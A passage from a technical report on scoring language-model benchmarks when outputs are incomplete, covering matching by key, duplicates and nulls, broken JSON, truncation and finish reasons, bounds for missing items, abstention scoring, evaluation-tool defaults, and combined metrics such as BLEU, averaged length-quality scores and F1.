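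Counting the headings gives the right total here but doesn't show which chapters are missing. If the scorer then matches by position, it will check the eleventh heading, which is chapter 40, against the requirements for chapter 11. Position matching does more damage in a table. If a model returns 99 of 100 rows, all correct, but leaves out row 3, every later row moves up by one and the scorer marks only the first two as correct.

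The solution is to match by key, an identifier that belongs to exactly one requested item. It can be a row number, a floor, a date or a combination of columns. In WideSearch, the key for the concert table is the date, so the scorer joins the model's table to the reference on that column. Unmatched reference rows count as missing, and unmatched rows in the model's table count as false positives. Because an agent may write the same name differently, a language model maps equivalent names to one form before the join. On a sample of 200 responses, the scorer's verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

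With this method, recall was below precision for every system tested in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, working as a single agent, had a precision of 57.3% and a recall of 37.2% when each cell counted as an item. Newer results on the same benchmark are similar. Five of the six methods compared in *SearchOS-V1* have a cell precision between 82.4% and 83.9% and a recall between 70.2% and 79.7%, so they differ mainly in how much of the table they find.

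Some lists have no reliable key for matching returned records to expected ones. Zhang and colleagues pair the records with an algorithm that minimises the total number of mismatched cells. Ferguson and colleagues give both lists to a judge model, which returns the matched pairs, the missed items and the spurious ones. If best-fit pairing accepts any pair, however poor, it may match a record the model invented with one it dropped. Precision and recall hardly change, because the cells are wrong either way, but the count of missing records falls by one. Requiring a minimum similarity for each pair prevents this.

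For the same reason, precision and recall can be equal even when records are missing. Zhang and colleagues note that a gap between the two in their benchmark points to dropped or extra records, since a wrong value lowers both equally. But a system that drops five records and invents five of the same size shows no gap.

Position matters when the order is part of the answer. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long procedures, including listing every city on a route. A route earned credit only if all of it matched the reference. GPT-4o's score fell from 98% on the shortest routes to 34% on the longest. Exact matching suits a route, but it gives the same score to an answer that stops one city early and one that never started. For a task that turns web pages into tables, *LongProc* compared rows instead and reported F1. GPT-4o's F1 fell less, from 87.0 to 65.5, as the tables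 grew.

### Rules for duplicates, placeholders and empty fields

Each of the following cases needs a counting rule before the run. Otherwise someone will have to decide how to count it after seeing which model benefits.

| What the answer contains | What a simple counter may record | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters 1–10, then chapter 40 | 40 chapters | Count distinct requested keys: 11 produced, 29 missing |
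| The same row twice | Two rows | Count the first copy and log the second as an extra |
| A row outside the request | One more row | Log it as an extra |
| "The rest follows the same pattern" | A complete answer | Count every item it stands for as missing |
| "Floors 12–40: offices" | 29 floors | Count them as missing unless the prompt allows ranges |
| A heading or key with nothing under it | One item | Count it as missing |
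| A heading followed by looping text | One item | Count it as produced and wrong |
| A record cut off partway | One record, or none | Count it as missing and log the cut |

The looping text also comes from VOLTBench. In one answer, the prose began to break down around chapter 19, and chapter 21 became a long string of phrases such as "greatly esteemed". Chapter 21 has a heading and text, so it counts as produced, but it cannot count as correct.

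Extras should be counted separately, as E, because they can hide missing items. Suppose a model is asked for 200 rows and returns 150 different ones, 120 of them correct, then repeats 50. The table has 200 rows, but the completion rate is 75%. Per-output accuracy is 120/150 (80%) if the denominator excludes the repeats and 120/200 (60%) if it includes them. The second, X/(M + E), suits a user who would have to find and delete the surplus rows. Either is defensible if the benchmark states which it uses, but only the first gives end-to-end accuracy when multiplied by the completion rate. When two copies of a row disagree, the scorer should always take the first, since choosing the better one would reward a model for guessing twice.

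A clear prompt prevents some of these disputes. The WideSearch concert task requires each show to be on its own line and forbids date ranges, so a line covering a week of shows clearly does not count as several rows.

Empty fields are harder to score, because a blank is sometimes the right answer. If a form has no middle name, for example, the correct output is null, the standard marker for "no value". The two ExtractBench benchmarks treat omitted fields differently. Zhang and colleagues score an omitted field as if the model had written null, and give credit when null is the correct answer. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a filled field, an explicit null and a field absent from the output. This lets them separate omission, where the model leaves out a value that exists, from hallucination, where it supplies one that doesn't.

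Completeness is safer to measure when values, explicit nulls and absent fields are counted separately. Suppose a form has 100 fields, 40 of them blank in the document, and a model returns one correct value and nothing else. A rule that credits omitted fields as null would score this answer 41%, but its score on the 60 fields that have a value would be 1/60, or 1.7%. If the prompt asks for null where there is no value, an explicit null should count as a produced item, whether right or wrong, and an absent field should count as missing.

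Checking that a field exists doesn't show whether it contains anything. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests 18 output formats, and o1-mini averaged 75.58. For formats such as JSON, most of the score is the share of expected field paths that appear in the output. The task sets these paths, so an output that omits one scores lower. But one kind of rule checks only whether at least one entry in a list has a given field. A list that should name 50 moons would pass that check with only one named.

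### Broken JSON

JSON is a text format that stores records as named fields inside nested brackets, and many extraction benchmarks require it. A strict parser, the program that reads the format, rejects the entire text over one misplaced character. If a model writes 149 complete records and the output stops in the middle of the 150th, the parser returns nothing and M appears to be 0. A repair tool that only adds the missing brackets may overcount, returning 150 records with no sign that the last is incomplete or that more should have followed.

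Ferguson and colleagues measured how much the strict rule matters for six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of 210 answers, 103 were invalid or missing. Thirty-one of these were invalid because of a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids, although the content around it may have been usable. Another nine broke off partway. Every field of an invalid answer stayed in the denominator as a failure, so the models passed 844 of 18,516 fields, or 4.6%. Among valid answers alone, the pass rate was 72.9%, so those answers must have covered about 1,160 fields, a completion rate of roughly 6%.

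GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid answers, 80.4%, but only 13 of its 35 answers were valid. On the full count it came fourth, with 4.0%. Ferguson and colleagues say its accuracy was high mainly because the documents it succeeded on were the easiest type. For the same reason, fixing the brackets would not raise the overall pass rate to 72.9%.

Forcing the models to write valid JSON did not help either. The providers' structured-output modes block any token that would break the required format, but the share of valid answers fell from 51% to 37%. One cause was that all three providers rejected the form for résumés.

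A benchmark can handle broken JSON as follows:

1. Save the raw text, and record whether a strict parser accepts it.
2. If it doesn't, recover the complete records with one fixed procedure for all models. Drop the unfinished record and log the repair.
3. Publish the strict and recovered scores side by side, with the same N.

The strict score shows what a program would have received, and the recovered score shows how much usable content the model wrote. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests extraction from everyday emails, also reports document validity separately from extraction accuracy. WideSearch uses only a strict rule and gives zero to any table that the scorer can't parse or that has the wrong columns. StructEval is more lenient and gives 20% of the score for valid syntax, so a valid object with none of the expected fields would still get 20%.

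### Pooled and per-response averages

Once each response has its counts, the benchmark has to combine them. A per-response average scores each response and then averages the scores. A pooled average adds up the counts across all responses before dividing. Suppose one response has 2 of 2 produced items correct and another has 150 of 200. The per-response average of X/M is (100% + 75%)/2, or 87.5%. The pooled average is 152/202, or 75.2%.

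The first figure measures the accuracy of a typical response, and the second measures the accuracy of a typical item. Neither reveals the short response. The per-response average rewards it by giving its two items as much weight as 200, while the pooled average would barely change if it were removed, falling from 75.2% to 75.0%.

The effect grows when most responses are short. Suppose a model answers ten requests for 200 items each. It returns just two items, both correct, for nine of the requests, and 200 items, 150 of them correct, for the tenth.

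| Ratio | Per-response average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| Per-output accuracy (X/M) | 97.5% | 77.1% |
| Completion rate (M/N) | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| End-to-end accuracy (X/N) | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The two averages agree on the last two ratios because every request has the same N. When N varies, they can differ widely there too, because long tasks dominate a pooled average. In Ferguson and colleagues' results, financial reports with 369 fields each make up 84% of all fields. No model returned a valid answer for any of them, so the pooled pass rate is only 4.6%. Averaging the same results per response gives about 25%, because the financial reports are only a fifth of the documents. The pooled figure suits someone who needs as many fields as possible from the whole collection, while the per-response figure suits someone who cares equally about each document.

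Per-response averages of precision and recall also can't be combined to get the average F1. In Zhang and colleagues' ExtractBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall on documents of more than 50 pages. Putting those two averages into the F1 formula gives 40.3%, but the published F1 is 27.9% because the benchmark calculates F1 for each document and then averages the scores.

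## Handling truncated, refused and failed responses

A model that returns 60 of 100 floors may have ended its answer early, reached a limit on output length, or lost its connection to a tool. A count of missing items doesn't distinguish these causes, but the cause determines what can be fixed and sometimes whether the missing items belong in the model's score.

### Causes and finish reasons

A model normally ends its answer by producing an end marker. If it doesn't, the software stops it at a fixed number of tokens. Model interfaces return a label with each response, called the finish reason or stop reason, that records what ended the text. This label and the rest of the run log are usually enough to sort missing output into six causes.

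| Cause | Signs in the log | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit reached | Finish reason is the limit, and the last item often breaks off | Count the missing items as wrong under that limit, or raise it and rerun every model |
| Early stop | Normal finish, fewer items than requested | Count them as wrong |
| Refusal | A refusal label, or a normal finish with text that declines | Count as wrong unless declining was correct, and log it separately |
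| Reasoning that never ends | Finish reason is the limit, with little or no visible answer | Same as for the length limit |
| Unparseable output | Normal finish, text present, parser fails | Recover the complete items and count the rest as wrong |
| Timeout or tool error | An error or time-limit entry in the run log | Rerun if the equipment failed; count as wrong if the model caused it or time was part of the task |

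Providers use different labels for why a response ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page, lists seven, including separate ones for reaching the requested token limit, filling the context window (all the text a model can handle at once) and refusing. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a response that reaches either limit gets the status "incomplete" and the same reason, "max_output_tokens". AWS's *MessageStopEvent* has extra labels for malformed output and malformed tool calls. A benchmark that compares providers needs to map these labels to one set of causes and keep the originals.

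A normal finish doesn't prove that the model treated the task as complete. Some software returns the same label, "stop", for the model's own end marker and for a stop sequence, a string the developer has set to end the text wherever it appears. If that string occurs in chapter 4, the answer ends there and looks like an early stop. Anthropic also describes empty responses that end normally after two or three tokens, often because the developer added text after a tool result. Its label "pause_turn" means that a loop of tool calls on Anthropic's servers has reached its limit, ten rounds by default, and that the program should send the response back so the model can continue. A benchmark that treats the paused response as final will wrongly record that the model stopped early.

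Refusals are easy to miss if they come as ordinary text. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, one model read an altered passage from *Hamlet* as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. When a refusal is labelled, Anthropic suggests retrying the request on a different Claude model. That is sensible in a product, but in a benchmark it would include a second model's answers in the first model's score.

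Reasoning models reason at length before the visible answer, and those tokens count toward the limit. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the limit before any visible text appears, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. A larger reserve doesn't always help. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long writing tasks, examined 1,400 answers from Qwen3-32B with no cap on its reasoning. In 210 of them (15%), the reasoning did not stop, and it often repeated large chunks of the prompt. (The paper's figure of 17.0% is the share of all labelled failures.) Reading the last few thousand tokens of a truncated response usually shows whether the model was still making progress or stuck in a loop.

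In the LALA benchmark's first run, Claude Fable 5 returned no text for six questions after three attempts at each, and the records don't show why. A log therefore also needs a category for unknown causes.

### The truncation rate

The truncation rate is the share of responses that hit the length limit. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) calculated it from the finish reasons in a test of writing to a requested length, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. They interpret it alongside a length score, which falls as the text gets further from the requested length. A low length score with a low truncation rate means the model ended early on its own. If the truncation rate is high instead, they infer that the model would have continued but ran out of room.

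One of their results shows that the second inference does not always hold. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that they fine-tuned with one method hit the output limit on most requests for 2,000 words or more. Its length scores were poor because it wrote far too much, and a higher limit would have made them worse. A low completion rate does not have this ambiguity, because it can only mean that requested items are missing.

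Token limits can unintentionally cut off a large share of a benchmark's responses. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to find out which questions a small, cheap model could answer and which needed a larger one. They allowed 256 tokens per answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 512 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. These limits cut off 65% of MMLU responses and 57% of MedQA responses. A judge model typically gave the partial answers no credit or half credit, so some questions looked too hard for every model partly because of the limit.

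A truncated response can still contain a readable answer. On MMLU, a program failed to find an answer letter in only 5.4% to 12.4% of responses, depending on the model, so most of the truncated ones must have contained one. Some of those letters may have come from the middle of the reasoning and not been the model's final choice. Garg and Sagtani attribute most of the unreadable answers to truncation, but also count them as formatting errors. Recording one main cause for each response would prevent that overlap.

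Garg and Sagtani recommend setting limits so that fewer than 5% of responses are truncated, and publishing the rate. This rule of thumb works better for short questions than for long lists, because the longest tasks are the most likely to hit the limit. Suppose 95 tasks request ten items each and five tasks request 500 each. If the limit cuts the five long answers in half, the truncation rate is 5%, but 1,250 of the 3,450 requested items (36%) are missing.

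The rate of unfinished responses also depends on the test setup as much as on the model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) split accuracy on reasoning problems into the share of responses that finished and the share of finished responses that were right. Under a limit of 32,768 tokens for prompt and answer together, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often didn't finish. One small model failed to finish 85.9% of a set of logic puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues treat such results as specific to the limit they chose, since models with larger context windows might do better under a higher limit.

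### Wrong, excluded or unknown

Once the causes are known and the failures of equipment have been rerun, the remaining gaps need a place in the score. Suppose a model produced a share c of the requested items and got a share a of those right. Let b be the accuracy it would have had on the missing items. Its accuracy on all N items would then be

ca + (1 − c)b.

The three common treatments differ only in what they assume about b, which nobody observes. The last column uses a = 0.98 and c = 0.03.

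| Treatment | Assumption | Accuracy on all items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing items as wrong | b = 0 | ca | 2.9% |
| Exclude missing items | b = a | a | 98% |
| Report bounds | b is between 0 and 1 | ca to ca + 1 − c | 2.9% to 99.9% |

Suppose a model returned a fraction c of the N requested items and got a fraction a of those right. It then has caN correct answers and (1 − c)N missing ones. If it would have got all the missing items wrong, the total correct stays at caN. If it would have got them all right, the total is caN + (1 − c)N. Dividing by N gives a lower bound on accuracy of ca and an upper bound of ca + (1 − c).

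In the example, a benchmark might have requested 10,000 items and received 300, of which 294 were right. Depending on the 9,700 missing items, the number correct could have been anything from 294 to 9,994. As a share of the items requested, the width of this range is 1 − c, where c is the completion rate, so only a higher completion rate can narrow it. Higher accuracy on the returned items moves the range up without changing its width.

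The lower bound is also the end-to-end accuracy, an exact measure of what the user received. The range matters when estimating how well the model would have done if it had attempted everything. Much of the disagreement over missing items comes from confusing these two measures.

Benchmarks that measure the answers a model delivers generally count missing or unusable ones as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this for refusals, unreadable answers and results lost from the run. This gives every model the same denominator and stops a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard questions. The drawback is that a lost file lowers a model's score as much as a wrong answer does, so questions affected by equipment failures should be rerun before scoring.

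Some benchmarks have no wrong answers. *GYROval* (2026) measures the cultural values that models express, so it excludes refusals and unreadable output. To check whether this affects the results, it repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that question. This check is useful, but it tests only one of the many ways the missing answers could differ.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how models reason about people's preferences, calculates scores under all three treatments. In one set of runs, 185 of 8,640 responses hit the token limit and stayed incomplete. The tasks come in groups of six, and one score gives credit only if all six answers are right.

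| Score | Missing counted as wrong | Incomplete units excluded | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks (a subset of 4,320) | 83.54% | 85.36% | 85.67% |
| Groups of six (all 1,440) | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

Excluding the incomplete groups gives a score above the upper bound, which is the score the model would have got if every missing answer had been right. Only 2.1% of responses were missing, but they affected 144 groups, or 10%. In 120 of these, the model had got another task wrong, so the group had already failed. Excluding all 144 removed those 120 certain failures from the denominator. A benchmark with all-or-nothing units should therefore calculate its bounds for those units, rather than apply the percentage of missing responses to the final score.

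Bounds can also settle a comparison. Garg and Sagtani excluded unreadable answers from their accuracy figures. Their smallest model got 53.2% of its readable MMLU answers right, and 87.6% of its answers were readable, so its accuracy over all answers is between 46.6% and 59.0%. The largest got 82.1% right with 94.6% readable, which puts it between 77.7% and 83.1%. The ranges don't overlap, so the larger model is ahead whatever the unreadable answers contained. Its published lead is 28.9 points, but the bounds allow anything from 18.7 to 36.5.

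When many responses are missing, the range of possible scores is too wide to be much use. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models had to choose between two options labelled A and B. Most did so more than 95% of the time, but one configuration of Gemini gave neither in 44.51% of cases. Its score could fall anywhere in a range about 44 points wide, which would rarely be enough to tell whether it did better or worse than another model.

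### Why the missing items differ from the rest

Excluding missing items assumes that they resemble the ones that came back. Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data, which *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies to model responses:

- Missing completely at random: the gaps have nothing to do with the items, as when an overloaded server drops requests.
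- Missing at random: despite the name, the gaps depend on something the benchmark has recorded, such as an item's position in the list.
- Missing not at random: the gaps depend on the missing results themselves, as when a model leaves out the items it would have got wrong.

Exclusion is generally harmless only under the first pattern. The paper mentions safety refusals under both the first and the third, and the third is the safer assumption. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of judge models, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none of the same prompts. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered. The study therefore reports worst-case bounds beside the scores for answered items.

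For long outputs, the best-documented difference between missing and produced items is their position. Both benchmarks named LongGenBench found that accuracy fell as the answer went on, so an answer that stops early leaves out the part where the model does worst. Xiao and colleagues labelled 172 failures in which the model followed instructions less well as the output grew, and another 375 in which it did the easy parts of a prompt and ignored the harder constraints. The second pattern can lower the accuracy of missing items even if they are scattered through the answer.

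Truncated responses probably come from harder questions too. Kaiser and colleagues found that among responses that finished, wrong ones were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones. Responses that hit a limit are the longest, so they would probably have been wrong more often than the rest. The results for the groups of six in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* are consistent with this. 83% of the groups with a missing response had already failed on another task, while 61% of the complete groups failed.

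Failures can also cluster on particular questions, so that whole questions go missing. The second run of the LALA benchmark used 2,131 reworded questions per model, an average of about nine versions of each original. Generation failed for 2.4% of responses overall, but for 36% of those from one model, Ministral Reasoning. For 23 of the original questions, every version failed for that model, which would almost never happen if failures were random, even at a rate of 36%.

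In all these cases, b is likely to be lower than a. If we can assume this, the upper bound falls from ca + 1 − c to a, the accuracy with missing items excluded, and the range in the example becomes 2.9% to 98%. The assumption can fail, for instance if a table puts its hardest rows first.

Evaluators can also estimate b by asking for the missing items in a new request. This estimate will probably be too high because models do better on short tasks, as GPT-4o did on LongGenBench's maths problems.

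### Small numbers and correlated items

A short output also gives little evidence about accuracy on the kind of items it does contain. Suppose a model returns three items and gets all three right. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 29% to 100%. The lower end is the accuracy p at which three out of three would happen 2.5% of the time, so p³ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.29. For perfect scores on 10, 30 and 200 items, the lower end is 69%, 88% and 98%. The usual margin-of-error formula gives 100% plus or minus zero for any perfect score, which can't be right for a sample of three.

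This interval reflects chance variation in the items the model returned, while the bounds account for the items it didn't return. If the task asked for 200 functions and the model wrote only three, all correct, the interval for functions like those three is 29% to 100%, and the bounds for all 200 are 1.5% to 100%.

The calculation treats the three items as independent, but items in the same response rarely are. A model that misreads a column heading may get the same field wrong in every row, and a model that starts with a good template may get every function right. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per response and ρ is the correlation between items in the same response. With ten responses of 20 items each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 200 items count as about 42 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, this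 raises the margin of error from about 5.5 points to about 12.

Resampling whole responses is simpler in practice. A program draws ten responses at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The spread of these scores reflects the correlation, so there is no need to estimate it, although ten responses give only a rough interval. Neither method works with a single response, however many items it contains.

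### When a blank is better than a guess

When a model can't answer a factual question, leaving it blank may be the best response, although this report has so far treated missing items as faults. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, allows for this by reporting per-output accuracy, which it calls "correct given attempted".

The 2024 results show why readers need the other counts. Per 1,000 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 289 right answers and 361 wrong ones, and left 350 blank. GPT-4o gave 382 right answers and 608 wrong ones, and left 10 blank. GPT-4o was right 93 more times and wrong 247 more times. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, Claude scores higher when k is greater than 93/247, or about 0.38.

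The same scoring determines when a model should guess. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, and a blank scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 50%. If it loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. Plain accuracy sets k to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, and tuning a model for accuracy does not reward it for answering "I don't know".

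JMed48k includes a test that removes the images from questions that need them. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing, and JMed48k scored these responses as wrong. This is consistent with an exam, which gives no marks for declining to answer, but a model that correctly reports the missing figure gets the same zero as one that guesses wrong.

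Benchmarks can give credit for declining if they label which questions have no answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes questions that can't be answered from the supplied documents, and it counts a refusal of one of these as correct if the model also identifies the right reason for refusing. In one of its two test sets, answer accuracy is calculated over only the answerable questions, and refusal accuracy over only the unanswerable ones. A model that declined every question would therefore do well on refusal accuracy but score zero on answer accuracy.

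If a model gives a confidence with each answer, a risk–coverage curve shows the trade-off between accepting more answers and making fewer errors. The scorer accepts answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the accepted answers (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). Suppose the 20 most confident answers out of 100 contain one error, the top 50 contain five, and all 100 contain 30. The risk is 5% at 20% coverage, 10% at 50% and 30% at full coverage. "Correct given attempted" corresponds to a single point on such a curve, where coverage is the share of questions the model attempted. Comparing two models fairly means reading both curves at the same coverage. The curve needs an answer for every question, so it can't account for answers lost to a length limit.

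In lists and tables, the scorer can distinguish declined items from omitted ones by the same rule that distinguishes explicit nulls from absent fields. If the prompt tells the model to write "unknown" where it can't find a value, the scorer can count a row marked "unknown" as an abstention. If the prompt asks for 200 functions, there is little reason to count missing ones as abstentions, because the model can attempt all of them.

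### What evaluation tools do by default

Evaluation software makes many of these choices automatically. In Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a sample is one task and the model's answer to it. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out which failures stay in the denominator, and other pages of the documentation cover errors and limits.

| What happened | Default in Inspect | Effect on accuracy |
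|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is in the wrong format | Incorrect | Counts as zero |
| Empty answer, or a refusal that the scorer detects | No answer | Counts as zero |
| The sample reaches a time, token, turn or message limit | Inspect scores whatever exists | Nearly always zero |
| An interface, container or scorer raises an error | The whole run stops; if set to continue, the sample has no score | Excluded |
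| The judge model's verdict is unreadable | Unscored | Excluded |

The documentation gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one with a scoring error and one with an unreadable verdict. Inspect excludes the last two and reports an accuracy of 0.5. With all four in the denominator, accuracy would be between 25% and 75%, depending on whether the two unscored answers were correct. Excluding them is reasonable in principle because the model caused neither failure, but it can bias the result if the judge fails more often on certain answers. It can also remove many samples, since one judge in *JudgeSense* declined a quarter of its items.

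The counts that Inspect prints beside the accuracy can also make a run look more complete than it was. Inspect records errors separately from unscored samples. When it runs each task several times, it averages the repeats before counting, so a task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt appears as a full success with nothing unscored. Averaging also turns "no answer" into an ordinary zero, so the summary no longer distinguishes blanks from wrong answers.

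Automatic retries and the handling of refusals are both worth checking before any comparison. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that automatic retries can shift the results, because tasks that tend to trigger an error get more attempts than the others. Inspect normally scores a refused sample on whatever the model produced, but UK AISI offers an option that turns refusals into errors. If the run is also set to continue after errors, those samples drop out of the denominator and accuracy goes up, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

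Scoring refusals as wrong answers can also hide them. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) studied how the date in a model's instructions affects its scores. A small Llama model lost accuracy under some dates because it refused to answer, and the scoring software marked these refusals wrong even when there was no answer letter to extract. Without a separate refusal rate, the drop in accuracy would look like a loss of knowledge.

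Other tools have different defaults. MASEval's *exception handling* includes errors that the agent caused and excludes infrastructure failures, as Inspect broadly does. But MASEval also excludes tasks that run past their deadline, while Inspect includes them, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. If an agent runs out of time on 20 of 100 tasks and gets 60 of the other 80 right, its accuracy would be 75% under MASEval's default and 60% under Inspect's, assuming that unfinished tasks get no credit.

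None of these defaults handles items missing inside an answer. Inspect treats a response with three of 200 requested functions as one sample with a valid score. The response raises no error and does not increase the unscored count, so the benchmark's own scorer has to compare the answer with the list of requested items.

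## Combining quality and completeness in one score

Counting the missing items gives two figures for each model, per-output accuracy (X/M) and completion rate (M/N). Many benchmarks merge them so that a leaderboard can be sorted by one number. Some of the formulas for doing this still favour short answers, and others reward padding.

### BLEU's brevity penalty

The problem is older than language models. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed an automatic way to score machine translations against human reference translations. The method calculates precision as the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in a reference. The paper gives the example of a two-word output, "of the", for a sentence whose references have 16 to 18 words. Both words and the pair appear in a reference, so precision is 2/2 for single words and 1/1 for pairs.

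Recall is the usual remedy, but it works badly with several reference translations, because a good translation uses only one of the alternative wordings. "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of the reference words than "I always do", and is plainly worse. Papineni and colleagues therefore multiplied precision by a brevity penalty. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, the penalty is

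- 1 if c is greater than r
- exp(1 − r/c) if c is less than or equal to r.

For a two-word output and a ten-word reference, BLEU's brevity penalty is exp(1 − 5), or about 0.018, so even perfect precision gives a score below 2%. For "of the", whose closest references have 16 words, the penalty is about 0.0009. Long outputs need no separate penalty because surplus words already lower precision. BLEU also limits the credit for repetition by counting a word at most as many times as it appears in any one reference, so an output of seven "the"s scores 2/7 instead of 7/7. Counting only the first copy of a duplicated row applies the same idea.

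BLEU calculates its brevity penalty from the total length of the whole test set, to avoid punishing small deviations on short sentences. That can hide a nearly empty output. Suppose ten sentences each have a ten-word reference. If nine translations have 11 words and the tenth has one, the total is 100 words and there is no penalty. The length score in VOLTBench (He et al.), the benchmark with tasks of up to 500 sections, has a similar weakness. It averages the lengths of five runs before comparing them with the target, so a run of twice the requested length cancels out an empty one. A benchmark that borrows the brevity penalty for lists or long documents should apply it to each response separately.

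### The arithmetic mean

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, built LongBench-Write, a set of 120 writing prompts that each specify a number of words. Every answer gets a length score and a quality score, both out of 100, and the final score is their mean. For quality, GPT-4o rates the answer on six criteria, such as relevance and coherence, with an instruction to ignore length. For an answer of l′ words to a request for l words, the length score is

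- 100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) if the answer is too short
- 100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) if it is too long.

The score reaches zero when an answer is a third of the target length or four times that length. It falls faster for short answers because Bai and colleagues consider them the worse problem. The table compares the score with the brevity penalty.

| Length as a share of the target | Brevity penalty × 100 | LongBench-Write length score |
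|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| 75% | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| 33.3% | 13.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0 |

The length score penalizes very short answers strictly enough, but averaging it with the quality score undoes most of that penalty. On prompts asking for 4,000 to 20,000 words, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0 for length and 78.7 for quality, an average of 39.4. None of its answers reached a third of the requested length. Suri-I-ORPO, a small model trained for long writing, scored 22.6 for length and 44.0 for quality on the same prompts, an average of 33.3, so GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher. Multiplying the two scores instead would give GPT-4 Turbo zero and Suri-I-ORPO about 10 out of 100.

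Averaging the quality and length scores lets a model keep half its quality score however little it writes. It also gives 50 out of 100 to an answer of exactly the right length with no merit.

A rising mean of the length and quality scores can also hide a loss of quality. In *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on long answers and tested it on LongBench-Write. In one version of the training, the mean rose from 67.4 to 72.0 because the length score rose by 15.7 points, while the quality score fell from 85.9 to 79.4. Readers can see the fall because the paper reports both scores as well as the mean. In 2026, He and colleagues still used the mean as their headline result on LongBench-Write, reporting 85.3 for their own method and 80.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

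### The product, and counting the shortfall twice

The product of per-output accuracy and completion rate is end-to-end accuracy, X/N. Unlike a mean, it goes to zero when either factor does.

The product equals X/N only if quality is a share of items. A judge's rating of 80 multiplied by a completion rate of 50% gives 40, but that doesn't mean 40% of the document is good. X/N also provides no incentive to leave out a doubtful item, since an extra wrong answer doesn't lower the score.

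Some benchmarks apply the completion rate to a score that already includes it. LongGenBench's combined score, wAvg, is the completion rate (CR) times STIC-2, its end-to-end accuracy. If both count the same items, this equals

(X/N) × (M/N) = (X/M) × (M/N)².

A model that stops halfway therefore loses three-quarters of its score instead of half. In the published results, the second multiplication changes the ranking of some leading models.

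| Version and model | CR | STIC-2 | wAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K, Llama3.1-70B | 79.3% | 29.2% | 23.1% |
| 16K, Qwen2-72B | 94.3% | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 32K, Qwen2-72B | 66.2% | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| 32K, Llama3.1-8B | 77.6% | 20.6% | 16.0% |

Wu and colleagues name Qwen2-72B as the best open model at 16K. That depends on the double count, because Llama3.1-70B met more of the requested constraints. They also say that Llama3.1-8B outperformed larger models at 32K. It did complete more of the task than Qwen2-72B, but it met fewer of the requested constraints, so its higher wAvg again depends on the double count. (The table in the paper also gives GPT-4o a wAvg of 15.3%, although its CR and STIC-2 multiply to 16.4%. The other entries match their products to within rounding.)

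A benchmark may have good reason to weight completeness more heavily than quality. VAHBench, which tests agents that make drama series, does so openly by raising quality to the power 3/4 and leaving completeness unchanged. wAvg counts missing items twice, because STIC-2 already includes them, but readers may not notice this since the score looks like a neutral combination of two separate measures.

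### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). With P = X/M and R = X/N, it simplifies to

F1 = 2 ÷ (M/X + N/X) = 2X/(M + N).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so very short answers score poorly. If a model writes only three of 200 requested functions and all three are correct, its F1 is 6/203, or 3.0%, while the arithmetic mean of its precision and recall is about 51%.

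F1 still penalizes missing items less than end-to-end accuracy does. Dividing F1, 2X/(M + N), by end-to-end accuracy, X/N, gives 2N/(M + N), which is 1 for a complete answer and approaches 2 as the answer shrinks. A model that returns half the items, all correct, has an end-to-end accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

Unlike X/N, F1 penalises wrong items, because each one adds to M. Suppose a model is considering one more item, with probability p of being right. The item raises the expected F1 only if

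(X + p)/(M + N + 1) > X/(M + N),

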